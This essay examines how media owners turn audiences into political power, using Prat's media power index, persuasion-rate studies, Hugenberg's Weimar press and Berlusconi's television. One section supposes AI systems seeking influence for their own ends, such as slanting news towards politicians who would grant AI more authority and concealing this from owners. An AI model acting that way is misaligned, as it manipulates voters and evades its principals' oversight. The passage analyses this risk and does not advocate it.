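# Media ownership as a route to political power, and what it teaches about AI systems that seek influence

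## How control of media can become political power

For more than a century, some owners of newspapers, film studios, television channels and online platforms have tried to turn their audiences into political power. In the 1890s, William Randolph Hearst's New York *Morning Journal* ran heavily slanted reports on the Cuban rebellion, and his campaign is often listed among the causes of the Spanish–American War of 1898. (Slant is a consistent tilt towards one side in what an outlet reports or omits.) After the Second World War, most Western democracies capped how many outlets one person could own. Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, describes those caps as a guard against owners like Hearst in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020). AI systems now also produce news, entertainment and conversation for mass audiences,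 which raises the question of how much we can learn from the history of press barons about a machine, or about a company run by machines.

### Votes, favours and office

The simplest way for a media owner to use an audience politically is to influence how it votes. Sheldon Adelson, an American casino magnate, launched the free newspaper *Israel Hayom* in 2007 to help Benjamin Netanyahu and his Likud party. Dragomir (2026), in *The Architecture of Media Capture*, puts the paper's losses over the following decade at well over $200 million and cites research that found it raised support for Likud where its readership was highest. An ordinary publisher would not accept such losses for long, but they make more sense as campaign spending.

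An owner can also trade coverage directly with a politician for money, a helpful regulation, or a policy the owner believes in. Prat gives the example of someone who owns a car manufacturer and a newspaper. Because the car business is worth far more, the owner may be willing to sacrifice the paper's credibility to get a tariff on imported cars. In a secret recording, Netanyahu negotiated with the Israeli newspaper owner Arnon Mozes for friendlier coverage in exchange for limits on the circulation of a rival daily. An owner can benefit from such a trade even if the coverage changes no votes, as long as the politician fears that it might.

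An owner can also stand for office. This removes the need to rely on a politician's promise of a favour, which the politician may not deliver and can break with few consequences where courts and journalists are weak. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned television channels in Italy before he became prime minister, is the best-known case. In practice the routes overlap. An owner with a reputation for swaying voters can ask for bigger favours, and one who wins office can pressure outlets that belong to other people.

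If this goes far enough, it becomes media capture, in which a government or private interest controls what outlets report by owning, paying or threatening them. Dragomir uses a narrower definition, in which most or all of a country's news outlets must work for a cartel of government and business. He finds four mechanisms behind it: governments take over the media regulator, install loyalists at the public broadcaster, steer state advertising towards friendly outlets, and help friendly businessmen buy the remaining outlets. The early steps tend to make the later ones easier. Captured outlets usually keep publishing, and there may be hundreds of them, so the number of outlets in a country is a poor test of capture.

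The usual defence is plurality, which means that several independently controlled sources reach the same public. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2015), gives plurality two aims. People should have a diversity of viewpoints available and actually consume them, and no single owner should have too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda.

Prat uses a simple game to argue that the number of owners matters. A government wants to bury a damaging story, and any outlet that prints it gains, say, $1 million in sales and prestige. If one owner controls every outlet, silence costs the government about $1 million. If there are ten independent owners, each knows that the other nine are staying quiet and that it could have the scoop to itself. Each therefore demands the full $1 million, and silence costs about $10 million, which some governments cannot afford. The cross-country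 pattern is consistent with this argument. Prat reports that leaders last about five years on average where the top five newspapers have less than 75% of the audience, and over ten years where they have more. But this is only a correlation, and causation could easily run the other way, since a leader who stays in power for a decade has plenty of time to help friends buy newspapers.

### How many people does a message persuade?

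People who watch a conservative channel vote conservative more often than people who don't. This is almost no evidence that the channel changes votes, because conservatives choose to watch it. Researchers get around this problem with natural experiments, which use an accident of history or geography, such as hills blocking a signal, to compare people who could watch a channel with people who couldn't.

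Fox News, the American conservative news channel, has provided two good natural experiments. Between 1996 and 2000 some towns got the channel on their cable systems while similar towns did not, largely by chance, and economists compared how the towns voted. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, instead used the channel's position in the local cable line-up. They checked that cable companies had not systematically given Fox News low numbers where its natural audience lived, and that the local cable position made no difference to satellite subscribers in the same area, who see a national line-up. If it had, the cause would have been something about the area, not the channel number.

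To compare results from such different settings, economists use the persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who received it and were not already going to behave that way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the formula:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who took the action in question, e_T and e_C are the shares of each who got the message, and y_0 is the share who would have taken the action without the message.

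Their example is a mailing that urges people to vote. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 people would vote anyway. The mailing reaches 100 of them, and turnout rises by only one percentage point, or ten extra voters. But 80 of the 100 recipients were already going to vote, so ten of the remaining 20 were persuaded, a persuasion rate of 50%.

For partisan news the rates in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey mostly fall between 10% and 20%:

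| Source of the slant | Effect on vote share | Persuasion rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, US presidential election, 2000 | about 0.4 points | 11.6% |
| NTV, an independent Russian channel, 1999 | 2.2 points | 10.2% |
| Free *Washington Post* subscriptions, Virginia, 2005 | 11.2 points | 20.0% |

The effects on the vote differ widely, mostly because the messages reached different numbers of people. The persuasion rate adjusts for audience size, so it depends on how a researcher counts the audience. If a researcher halves the estimated number of viewers, the persuasion rate doubles, even though the votes in each town haven't changed.

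The *Washington Post* figure is the least reliable of these. It relies on survey respondents' own reports of how they voted, and free copies of the right-wing *Washington Times* also seemed to push readers towards the Democrat, though that effect was not statistically significant. Perhaps both papers carried news that made the Democrat look good, in which case their slant mattered little.

Studies don't always find that partisan media change votes. In American data from 1868 to 1940, the opening or closing of a partisan newspaper had no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote. Newspaper endorsements influenced readers only when the paper backed a party it normally opposed. Readers seem to discount a paper they know is partisan, so an owner's influence probably depends a good deal on whether the audience knows what the owner wants.

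### The media power index

A persuasion rate describes what one outlet did in one episode, but regulators want to know in advance how much damage an owner could do. Market share doesn't help them much. American television scored 253 out of 10,000 on the standard antitrust index, and the Justice Department treats anything under 1,500 as unconcentrated. Yet many Americans got all their political news from one or two channels.

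*Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make electoral decisions they would not make if reporting were unbiased. Prat then looks for the largest value this power could take, starting with the sources each voter follows. In the simplest version, a source's attention share for one voter is one divided by the number of sources that voter follows. The source's overall attention share is the average across all voters.

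Suppose there are five voters, each standing for a fifth of the electorate, and three outlets.

| Voter | Channel | Paper | Website |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Carla | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dev | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Eva | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Attention share** | **0.4** | **0.3** | **0.3** |

Every outlet reaches three out of five voters, so their audiences are the same size. The channel still has the largest attention share because Ana follows no other outlet.

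Now comes the worst case. The owner of one outlet wants candidate A to win and cares about nothing else, neither profit nor reputation. Voters are naive, meaning that they take the news at face value and make no allowance for bias. They do not switch to another source, and the other outlets do not react. Say candidate B would get a share s of the vote under honest reporting. An owner with attention share a takes that fraction of B's voters away, and B is left with (1 − a) × s. The owner can just force a tie when

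(1 − a) × s = 1/2

B's honest lead over A would have been s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Solving the equation for s and putting the answer into that expression gives the largest lead the owner can wipe out. This is the media power index in its simplest form, as it appears in Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, the working draft of the same paper:

power = min(1, a / (1 − a))

The channel's index is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. This means it can force a draw in an election that B would have won by about 83% to 17% under honest reporting. The paper and the website each score 0.43. If the channel's owner bought the paper, their combined attention share would be 0.7. The fraction would then be more than two, so the index would stop at its maximum of 1, and the owner could decide any election. This is why a regulator might review mergers by attention share.

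Much of this depends on every voter being naive. Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?* (2019), add a share v of naive voters and treat the rest as immune, which changes the formula to va / (1 − va). If one voter in ten is naive, the channel's index drops from 0.67 to about 0.04. The channel could then overturn a four-point lead, which still matters in a close race.

The simple formula also assumes that voters remember only one news item when they vote. Prat's full worst case lets memory vary between groups of voters in whatever way most helps the owner. It has no simple formula, so he solves it numerically. For American outlets in 2012, using the full worst case roughly doubled the index but barely changed the outlets' ranking.

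### What the index shows for real owners

Prat applied the index to Pew Research Center surveys of where Americans got their news from 2000 to 2012. Only the last two surveys covered all the main platforms. On the simple formula, the 2012 figures were 0.221 for News Corp (Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*), 0.153 for Comcast (NBC and MSNBC) and 0.120 for Time Warner (whose sources included CNN). The most powerful newspaper, the *New York Times*, came tenth.

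He concluded that one cannot rule out that each of the three conglomerates could swing most presidential elections on its own. Over the previous 50 years, the gap between the two main parties had averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the gaps follow a normal curve, roughly two elections in three are closer than Time Warner's 12 points, and more than nine in ten are closer than News Corp's 22.

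These figures are upper bounds on an owner's actual influence, because every assumption behind the index favours the owner. In practice, owners usually care about money, and audiences can leave, as a minority of Italian viewers did when Berlusconi was in power. If no voters are naive, the owner's actual influence is zero.

Prat also tried to find a more realistic number. He took the top of the range for Fox News in 2000, a gain of 0.7 points for the Republicans, and calculated that 8.5% of voters would have to be naive to produce it. At that share, News Corp had about a 9% chance of being able to swing a presidential election. He then repeated the calculation with an early estimate by Martin and Yurukoglu and got a share above 80%, which put Fox News not far below its theoretical maximum. That share may well be too high, because it scales the effect of four extra minutes of viewing up to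 an hour a week. Even so, two respectable studies of the same channel lead to shares about ten times apart. Nobody seems to know where the true figure lies between the minimum and the maximum.

The cross-country results come from a 2017 online survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which covered more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. In every country at least one organisation had an attention share of 8% or more. The leading organisation's share averaged about 12% across countries, and its index averaged 15% if all voters were naive. If only a quarter of voters were naive, every country would still have an organisation able to shift 1% of the vote, enough to close a two-point gap. Television dominated. Of the 88 organisations that made some country's top three, 72 were mainly broadcasters and only four were mainly internet companies. One of those four, Facebook, made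 the top three in 14 countries. In the United States it reached more people than News Corp did, but its index was about half as large because its users followed many other sources as well.

Kennedy and Prat also found that richer and better-educated people follow more sources. They estimate that a man with a high income and a graduate degree follows about ten, while a woman with a low income and no college degree follows about six. If the theory is right, poorer voters are easier to manipulate, however good their judgement, because they have fewer sources to check a story against.

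The BBC, the public broadcaster, had the highest score in Britain, with an attention share of 0.25 and an index of 0.34. Whether that is alarming depends on who controls the BBC and what they want, neither of which the index measures. The scores also depend on the survey used. News Corp scored 0.22 in Pew's telephone survey of 2012 and 0.12 in the online survey of 2017, and at least part of that drop is probably because people who answer online surveys report using more sources. The 2017 survey also didn't record how much time people spent on each source. Finally, stories spread through friends and other outlets, so an owner may influence people who never open the paper, and the "upper bound" could therefore be too low.

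When politicians and media owners trade favours, the most influence an owner could have may matter more than the influence the owner actually has. A prime minister deciding whether to offend an owner knows no more than economists do about how much influence the owner really has, and may prefer not to test it.

### People using AI, AI-run firms and AI systems with their own ends

The index does not require the owner to be a person. Kennedy and Prat count Google News as a source even though it writes no stories, because whoever controls its algorithm could favour some stories over others. A chatbot that answers questions about politics would count for the same reason, though it matters who controls its answers.

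Often the one seeking influence will be a person using AI. A party or a press owner might have AI systems write thousands of slanted articles. Because people are behind the effort, there is somebody to vote out, sue or prosecute. Older cases apply with little adjustment, except that the writing costs less.

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make the daily decisions, whoever legally owns it. Such a firm might slant its news or cultivate a minister because doing so raised profits. Adelson knew what he was paying for, but the shareholders of an AI-run firm might never learn what it had done. It is also less clear whom a regulator should question.

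An AI system might also seek influence for its own ends. AI influence-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gathers attention, money, allies or authority beyond what its task and its principals (the people or organisations it acts for) call for. A system that raises a broadcaster's ratings on the broadcaster's instructions is not seeking influence in this sense. It would be if it also started, without being asked, to favour politicians who would give AI systems more authority. Some people argue that AI could gain power in this way through culture, which includes stories and companionship as well as news. Standing for office would presumably take a human candidate, but a system could sway votes or trade favours without one.

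It can be hard for outsiders to tell why an article is slanted. The article reads the same whether a proprietor ordered the slant, a firm's software found that the slant sold, or an AI system slanted it for its own purposes. An AI system in an AI-run firm could also do its job and seek influence at the same time, just as Hearst could use the same front page to sell newspapers and push for a war.

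## Alfred Hugenberg's newspapers and films in Germany, 1916–1933

Alfred Hugenberg was a Prussian civil servant who became chairman of Krupp, the steel and arms maker, and then built the largest right-wing media group in the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933. In 1926 a left-wing journalist called him "Germany's secret king". Two years later he took over a political party, and in January 1933 he joined Adolf Hitler's first cabinet, where he lasted five months. When he became a minister, his party's vote share was about 40% lower than when he became its leader.

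### From owning papers to supplying them

Hugenberg and fellow industrialists began buying media companies shortly before the First World War. *The Death of News?* (Tworek, 2017) describes how they used trusts and holding companies, often in the names of Hugenberg's close friends, to make it hard for outsiders to see who owned what. In 1916 Hugenberg bought August Scherl, a struggling Berlin publisher whose titles included the daily *Berliner Lokal-Anzeiger* and the popular magazine *Die Gartenlaube*.

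Owning a newspaper was an unreliable way to change its readers' views. Before the war, industrialists in Hugenberg's circle subsidised several liberal papers and tried to dictate everything from appointments to the politics of single articles. One paper they interfered with, the *Münchner-Augsburger Abendzeitung*, sold 50,000 copies a day before the war and 13,000 by 1927, and by then it needed subsidies to survive. War and inflation hurt every German newspaper, but Tworek blames this collapse on the interference.

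The group then turned to selling services to papers it did not own. Germany had 3,689 newspapers in 1919–20, and fewer than one in a hundred sold more than 100,000 copies. Most were small businesses with little cash, and the inflation of the early 1920s nearly ruined them. In July 1922 newsprint cost 94 times as much as a year earlier. Parliament passed a law that month to cap the price and make large wood producers compensate the press, but it left enforcement to the federal states, and little changed. About 300 papers folded. The survivors needed credit and cheap copy, and Hugenberg supplied both.

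The credit came from two lending companies that Hugenberg set up in 1922. A publisher who took a loan had to hand over his accounting to Vera, Hugenberg's consultancy for newspapers in trouble, and subscribe to Hugenberg's news agency, the Telegraphen-Union. The cheap copy came from Wipro, a service that supplied templates of finished pages with gaps for the paper's title and local news. Wipro cut its prices until it was the only service struggling papers could afford. Around 1,200 of the country's 3,200 newspapers relied entirely on syndicated material at the time, and Wipro supplied about 400 of them.

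The news agency reached further still. TIME's *Press* (1933) reported that it had 1,600 German papers as customers, against about 600 for Wolff, its semi-official rival. The larger figure probably came from Hugenberg's own side, because the Nazi propagandist Hadamovsky (1933) gives the same number in *Propaganda and National Power* and attributes it to a member of Hugenberg's circle. Hadamovsky adds that many of these papers also took Wolff's service.

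Attention shares help show why Hugenberg could reach more readers by supplying papers than by owning them. Suppose a reader follows two local papers, each owned by a different family. If both papers take all their national news from the Telegraphen-Union, Hugenberg's share of this reader's attention to national news is one, even though his share counted by ownership is zero. This is plausible because TIME reported that in towns with two competing papers, a subsidiary of the agency rewrote its dispatches so that both could print them. Families still owned about 80% of German newspapers in 1926, so a regulator who looked only at ownership would have thought the press was very healthy.

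Supplying copy also hid where the news came from. A subscriber to a family-owned country paper had little reason to connect its news with Hugenberg, and so little reason to discount it.

In 1927 Hugenberg's group bought Ufa, Germany's biggest film company, which was close to bankruptcy. Ufa made newsreels as well as feature films, so he could now reach people who rarely opened a newspaper.

### The party leader

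The German National People's Party (DNVP) was the largest conservative party in the republic. Its members mostly disliked the new democracy but disagreed about whether to work within it. Hugenberg, who belonged to the hard line, became chairman in October 1928, after a bad election. (The British press owners Lord Beaverbrook and Lord Rothermere started a party of their own in the same period.)

Hugenberg's first large campaign was against the Young Plan, a new schedule for Germany's war reparations. He brought Hitler's Nazi party, then very small, into a joint committee of the nationalist right, which forced a referendum in December 1929 on a "Law against the Enslavement of the German People". The law needed at least half of the electorate to turn out to pass, but fewer than one in six did.

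The party's results in national elections were poor:

| Election | DNVP | Nazi party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1924 | 20.5% | did not stand |
| May 1928 | 14.2% | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | 7.0% | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | 5.9% | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 8.3% | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | 8.0% | 43.9% |

The first fall in the DNVP's vote came before Hugenberg became chairman, so he wasn't solely to blame. The second came after he had led the party for two years, when he had the whole media group at his disposal. The DNVP recovered slightly in November 1932, when the Nazi vote fell, which suggests the two parties were competing for some of the same voters.

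Hugenberg nevertheless kept returning to the alliance. He and Hitler appeared together at a nationalist rally in Bad Harzburg in October 1931, although their parties backed rival candidates for president the following spring. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, Hugenberg took the ministries of economics and agriculture. In the March election the Nazis fell short of a majority, and the 8% won by Hugenberg's party brought the coalition's share above half of the vote.

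Hitler needed those votes only briefly. Before the end of March, parliament had given his government the power to make laws without it. Hugenberg left the cabinet in June, and by the summer the Nazis had outlawed every party but their own. He kept his publishing house, and Ufa until 1937, but owning them no longer gave him much influence. The new propaganda ministry sent every newspaper in the country daily instructions on how to report the news (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Writing the News*).

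### Fulda's puzzle

Most newspapermen in Weimar Germany assumed that the press led its readers. Hung's *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide* quotes Hugenberg calling the press a "channel to the brains of the people". Georg Bernhard, who edited the liberal *Vossische Zeitung*, thought Germans simply believed what they read in their paper.

The election of September 1930 made this hard to believe. The Nazi share of the vote rose sevenfold, although the party's own newspapers were badly produced and had far fewer readers than the mainstream press. A few weeks later, the editor of the Social Democrats' main newspaper told a congress of sociologists that the losers were the liberal publishers Mosse and Ullstein and Hugenberg's publishing house, Scherl.

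Bernhard Fulda's *Press and Politics in the Weimar Republic* (2009) examines why, when everyone thought the press had immense power, a politician "whose party press had been strikingly unsuccessful" came to rule Germany. The quoted words are from the book's description at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Fulda found that in the referendums of the 1920s people did not necessarily follow their newspapers' advice on how to vote. He also argued that heavy coverage of political scandals made readers more sceptical of democracy. If he is right, a newspaper could badly damage the republic without winning any votes for its own party. The votes might go to whichever party looked least like part of the system, which by 1930 was no longer the DNVP.

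Hung argues that readers had more control than publishers imagined, picking what they liked from a paper and ignoring its advice on how to vote. In October 1929 an Ullstein branch manager in Berlin reported that long-standing subscribers to the *Vossische Zeitung* were cancelling because it had become too partisan. By December 1931 Ullstein's management was telling its editors to stop supporting any party. Hermann Ullstein, a member of the family, later guessed that half of the firm's readers had "inwardly" been in Hitler's camp. This is better evidence of what publishers feared than of how their readers voted, but the fear led Ullstein, the country's biggest publisher, to soften its opposition to the Nazis a year before they took power.

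Hitler's speeches do not explain the puzzle either. The political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert examined 455 of his public appearances between 1927 and 1933 and found that they made little difference to the vote (Hertie School, *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*). The economic depression that began in 1929 probably mattered more than speeches or newspapers.

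Newspapers could still affect elections. *Political power of the press in the Weimar Republic* (Nguyen, 2022) uses the growth of Berlin's railways, which changed how many newspapers reached each district, to study their effect. Higher circulation raised turnout in fourteen outer districts and made voters more polarised. Partisan newspapers also raised their own party's share of the vote, more so in national elections than in local ones. The effect came from tabloids and mass-market papers, not from elite political papers.

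That last finding partly explains the puzzle. The *Vossische Zeitung*, often cited as an example of the liberal press's failure, was an elite broadsheet, the kind of paper that Nguyen found did not change votes. A newspaper can also win its party some votes while the party loses many more for other reasons, as may have happened to the DNVP. There are two reasons for caution. Railways carry commuters and campaigners as well as newspapers, and Berlin, with its many competing titles, was very different from the small towns where Hugenberg's ready-made pages were often the cheapest thing to print.

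### Radio changes sides

Radio provides a better test of media's effect on votes than newspapers do because its political content changed direction twice in four years, while reception improved much more gradually. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses these changes to estimate how many votes radio shifted.

The state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924. A 1926 regulation kept politics off the air until 1929, when the government began to broadcast political news and speeches in its own favour to try to defeat the Young Plan referendum. It gave the Communists no airtime and the Nazis almost none. Adena and colleagues counted four radio appearances by Nazi officials in the ten years before Hitler became chancellor, and 28 in the five weeks between his appointment and the March election,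 16 of them by Hitler.

To measure who could listen, they calculated the strength of the radio signal in more than 900 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They then compared signal strength with the number of radio subscriptions. A stronger signal brought in more subscribers only within a middle range, because reception was too poor below that range and already good above it.

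Most of the variation in signal strength came from distance to a transmitter, because much of Germany is too flat for hills to create a natural experiment by themselves. This is a weakness, because the transmitters stood near big cities, and people in and around them may have voted differently anyway. Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, distance to the nearest sizeable city, religion, occupation and how each district had voted in 1924. They also followed the same districts over time as their signal improved. The most reassuring check is the 1928 election, when radio carried no politics and signal strength had no significant relationship with the Nazi vote.

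After the government began using radio, the Nazis grew more slowly where people could hear it. An increase of 8.2 percentage points in predicted radio subscriptions, about the typical difference between districts, cut the Nazi gain between 1928 and 1930 by 1.8 points. In March 1933 the same increase added one point to the Nazi gain since November. The authors also estimated what would have happened with no radio at all:

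| Election | Radio favoured | Actual Nazi share | Estimated share without radio | Persuasion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1930 | the government | 18.2% | 22.3% | 36.8% |
| March 1933 | the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% | 9.8% |

The republic's broadcasters had an easier task than the Nazis, so the nearly fourfold difference in the last column is not a measure of their relative skill at persuasion. In 1930 the message was to avoid the extremist parties, and a listener could follow it by voting for any other party or staying at home. The Nazis had to get people to vote for one party in only five weeks, and they aimed their campaign at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Both rates assume four eligible voters per subscription, and the estimates without radio extrapolate from districts with more or fewer listeners to a country with none.

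The March election was unfair. The government had suspended civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders, and Nazi violence was spreading. But these conditions could explain the radio result only if intimidation worked better in places with good reception. New transmitters don't explain the reversal, since it appears even when each district's signal is held at its level in any single year from 1928 to 1933.

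The evidence from other votes of the period is similar but weaker. Better radio reception lowered support for the 1929 referendum. In the 1932 presidential election, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, got airtime. Radio seems to have helped him against Hitler, but only one of the four estimates was statistically significant.

Radio also affected Nazi party membership. In 1932 new memberships had no significant relationship with radio reception. Between February and May 1933 they rose faster where reception was better, and Adena and colleagues calculate that radio persuaded 58% of the people who joined in those months. That figure is probably better read as evidence of a large effect than as a precise estimate. Many people had practical reasons to join a party that had just taken over the state, and for some of them the broadcasts may mainly have been news of who had won.

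Later in the 1930s, radio increased denunciations of Jews, but the effect depended heavily on the listeners. On average, a typical increase in signal strength raised the number of Jews deported from a city before 1942 by 21%, and the number of antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* by 22%. Among cities that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century, Adena and colleagues found that the effect was two to four times the average where townspeople had attacked that community during the Black Death. In cities without such attacks, better reception reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Propaganda therefore backfired in some places even though the state had a monopoly on radio.

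### Who inherits a central channel

The Nazis inherited a state-run radio system in 1933. In the second half of 1932, Franz von Papen's conservative government had nationalised the regional companies and put them under the Interior Ministry, which ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". Many broadcasters whom the authorities considered unwelcome lost their jobs at the same time, according to an exhibition guide from the Schirn, a Frankfurt gallery. Papen used the network that autumn to campaign against Hitler. Three months later Hitler controlled it, and the practice of keeping the government's opponents off the air was already established.

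Adena and colleagues conclude that limits on extremist speech can help the media protect a young democracy. Their figures for 1930 support this, but the limits lasted only as long as the government that enforced them. A broadcasting network controlled by several independent bodies would have been less useful to the republic in 1930 but harder for Hitler to take over in 1933. West Germany's postwar broadcasting rules leaned towards protection against such a takeover.

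The same thing happened to Hugenberg's news agency. In 1933 Hadamovsky was already arguing for a single state-backed service to supply press, radio and pictures. That December the regime merged the Telegraphen-Union with Wolff into a new German News Bureau. TIME reported with surprise that the bureau's head was Otto Mejer, who had run the Telegraphen-Union since 1921 and was known as a staunch nationalist. Hugenberg had spent years making hundreds of local papers dependent on him for national news, and the Nazis now controlled that supply without having had to replace the manager.

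Having about 4,700 separate newspapers before the Nazi takeover did not protect the German press either. A government that controlled the police could close them or give them orders. This took until the summer of 1933, whereas the government took control of radio within days, in time for the last election in which other parties could stand.

### Did Hugenberg's press make Hitler respectable?

Popular accounts often credit Hugenberg with making Hitler acceptable to middle-class Germans, with some justification. The 1929 campaign gave Hitler, whose party had 2.6% of the vote, a place beside established conservatives, and Hugenberg's newspapers promoted the cause. Tworek writes that years of nationalist and anti-Communist copy "arguably" made readers more open to the Nazis. In *Agencies of disruption*, a review of Tworek's later book on German news agencies, Stuttaford finds a similar argument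 in the book, along with a warning that Germany's elites may have overestimated what control of the news could do.

Nobody in this debate has shown how the papers affected readers. Tworek accepts that it is very hard to connect newspapers with votes in this period. The Nazi breakthrough came nine months after the Young Plan campaign, but it also came after the start of the depression, which alone could have moved voters to Hitler. Nguyen's results make it plausible that Hugenberg's mass-market papers changed some votes. However, the partisan papers in that study helped their own parties, and Hugenberg's party was the DNVP, not the Nazi party.

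A second version of the claim is that Hugenberg vouched for Hitler among the conservative elites who eventually handed him power. Jones, in *The German Right in the Weimar Republic*, gives reasons to doubt that Hugenberg still had much standing. By the end of the republic, Jones argues, Hugenberg and the old right could not negotiate from a position of strength with Hitler or anyone else, and Papen arguably did more than any other individual to make Hitler chancellor. Jones also thinks that divisions on the right were as important to Hitler's rise as divisions on the left. Hugenberg may have helped Hitler most through these divisions on the right, since the main conservative alternative to the Nazis lost half its vote in Hugenberg's first two years as its chairman.

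It might still be possible to test whether Hugenberg's copy prepared readers for Hitler. Some towns had a newspaper that printed Wipro's pages, while similar towns had one that could afford its own reporters. If the copy had this effect, the Nazi vote should have grown faster after 1929 in the Wipro towns than in the other towns that the depression hit equally hard.

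## Silvio Berlusconi's television channels in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi was a property developer from Milan who built Italy's largest private television group in the 1980s and was prime minister three times between 1994 and 2011. He founded a new party, Forza Italia, and won a national election three months later, whereas Hugenberg took over an established party and lost half of its vote within two years. Economists have studied Berlusconi's channels unusually closely, so Italy is a good case for judging how much of his success came from television.

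### From local stations to a national network

Until 1976 the state broadcaster, RAI, had a legal monopoly on Italian television. The justification was that the state would be more impartial than a private owner. In practice, a 1975 reform divided RAI's channels among the three main parties, according to *Visit to Italy* (2005), a report by the media-freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

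In 1976 the Constitutional Court allowed private stations, but only local ones. Berlusconi and several publishers got round this limit in the same way. They signed up nominally independent local stations and had them all show the same tapes at the same time, which looked to viewers like a national channel. Berlusconi launched his network, Canale 5, in 1980. The court ruled these arrangements illegal in 1981, but he still bought two rival networks, Italia 1 and Rete 4, from the publishers Rusconi and Mondadori between 1982 and 1984.

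In October 1984 prosecutors in Turin and Rome demanded that Berlusconi's company disconnect its transmitters. Bettino Craxi, the Socialist prime minister and Berlusconi's long-standing political sponsor, issued an emergency decree that lifted the restrictions, and parliament later made it law. This was probably the most valuable favour of Berlusconi's career, and he received it ten years before he held any office.

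*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2019, traces how Berlusconi's television group, later called Mediaset, then expanded. In 1985 the group had 1,710 transmitters and reached about half of the population with a good signal. By 1987 it had 3,800 and reached 87%. Its audience was by then about as large as RAI's, and it sold more advertising than anyone else in the country.

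A 1990 law finally legalised national private channels. It allowed one owner to hold three, the number Berlusconi and RAI each had, and left little room for new competitors. Italians called such laws "photocopy" laws because they copied into law whatever the broadcasters had already built.

### A party in three months

In 1992 and 1993 corruption scandals destroyed the parties that had governed Italy for over a decade, including Craxi's Socialists. This left Berlusconi without his protectors before the early election of March 1994. The heirs of the Italian Communist Party, who had long criticised Mediaset's dominance and wanted to reform the industry, were the favourites to win. In December 1993 Berlusconi announced the creation of Forza Italia. By his own account he had not meant to enter politics before the crisis, and fear for his company was at least a large part of the reason he did.

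The party had few members, hardly any local branches and a vague programme. This made it easy to ally with both the separatist Northern League in the north and the post-fascist National Alliance in the south, which had little in common. The coalition won and Berlusconi became prime minister. His first government soon fell. He lost narrowly in 1996, won in 2001, lost narrowly again in 2006 and won in 2008.

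As prime minister, Berlusconi also gained influence over his competitor, RAI. Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015), in *Telecracy*, count six of the seven national channels as under his control while he was in office, because he chose the main executives at both RAI and Mediaset. When he was out of office, he still controlled his own three channels, and some of his appointees at RAI stayed on.

### The effect of early reception

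Until 1991 Mediaset's channels carried no news. They showed foreign series, soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, while RAI gave much more of its airtime to news and educational programmes. By the time Mediaset introduced news, nearly every household could receive it. Towns that got a good signal early therefore had several extra years of Mediaset's entertainment, but not of its news.

Durante and colleagues used this difference as a natural experiment. Mediaset gave them the position, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters, and they calculated the signal strength in each of about 8,100 municipalities with engineering software. They then repeated the calculation for an imaginary Italy without hills or other obstacles. In simplified form, they estimated

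vote share = β × actual signal + γ × signal without obstacles + other factors

The second term accounts for a town's distance from the transmitters and for their power, so that nearness to a big city does not distort the result. β is then estimated from signal differences caused by terrain, such as a ridge that blocks the signal to one of two towns equally far from a mast. The other factors include altitude, income and education, and the study compares towns in the same small area. This design is more convincing than that of the German radio study, which had to rely mostly on distance.

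It is also unlikely that anyone placed the transmitters with elections in mind. Mediaset acquired them when it bought local stations, years before Berlusconi had a party. After the adjustments, the 1985 signal was not significantly related to how towns had voted for the main parties between 1976 and 1992.

The effects below are for an increase of one standard deviation in the 1985 signal, which is roughly the typical difference between towns.

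| Election | Effect on Forza Italia's vote share | Result for Berlusconi's coalition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | +0.85 points | won |
| 1996 | +0.71 points | lost |
| 2001 | +0.83 points | won |
| 2006 | +0.95 points | lost |
| 2008 | +1.02 points | won |
| 2013 | +0.20 points (not significant) | lost |

An effect of about one point is small next to Forza Italia's 21% of the vote in 1994, but it came from only a few extra years of viewing and lasted more than twenty years. Durante and colleagues estimate that towns reached before 1985 had about seven years of Mediaset entertainment by 1990, and other towns about four. The effect is therefore 0.28 points per extra year. The average Italian had five and a half years. If each year of viewing adds the same amount, which nobody can check, Forza Italia's 1994 vote share would have been about 1.5 points lower without any Mediaset entertainment.

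Three of these elections filled most seats in single-member districts, where a small shift in votes can change many results. Durante and colleagues calculate that without the entertainment channels, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of these seats in 1994, 61 fewer in 1996 and 40 fewer in 2001. They assume that the lost votes would have gone to the coalition's main rival, so these are probably overestimates.

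### Why would quiz shows change votes?

In election surveys, the same increase in signal raised the probability of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under ten in 1985, and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or older. There was no significant effect for the ages in between.

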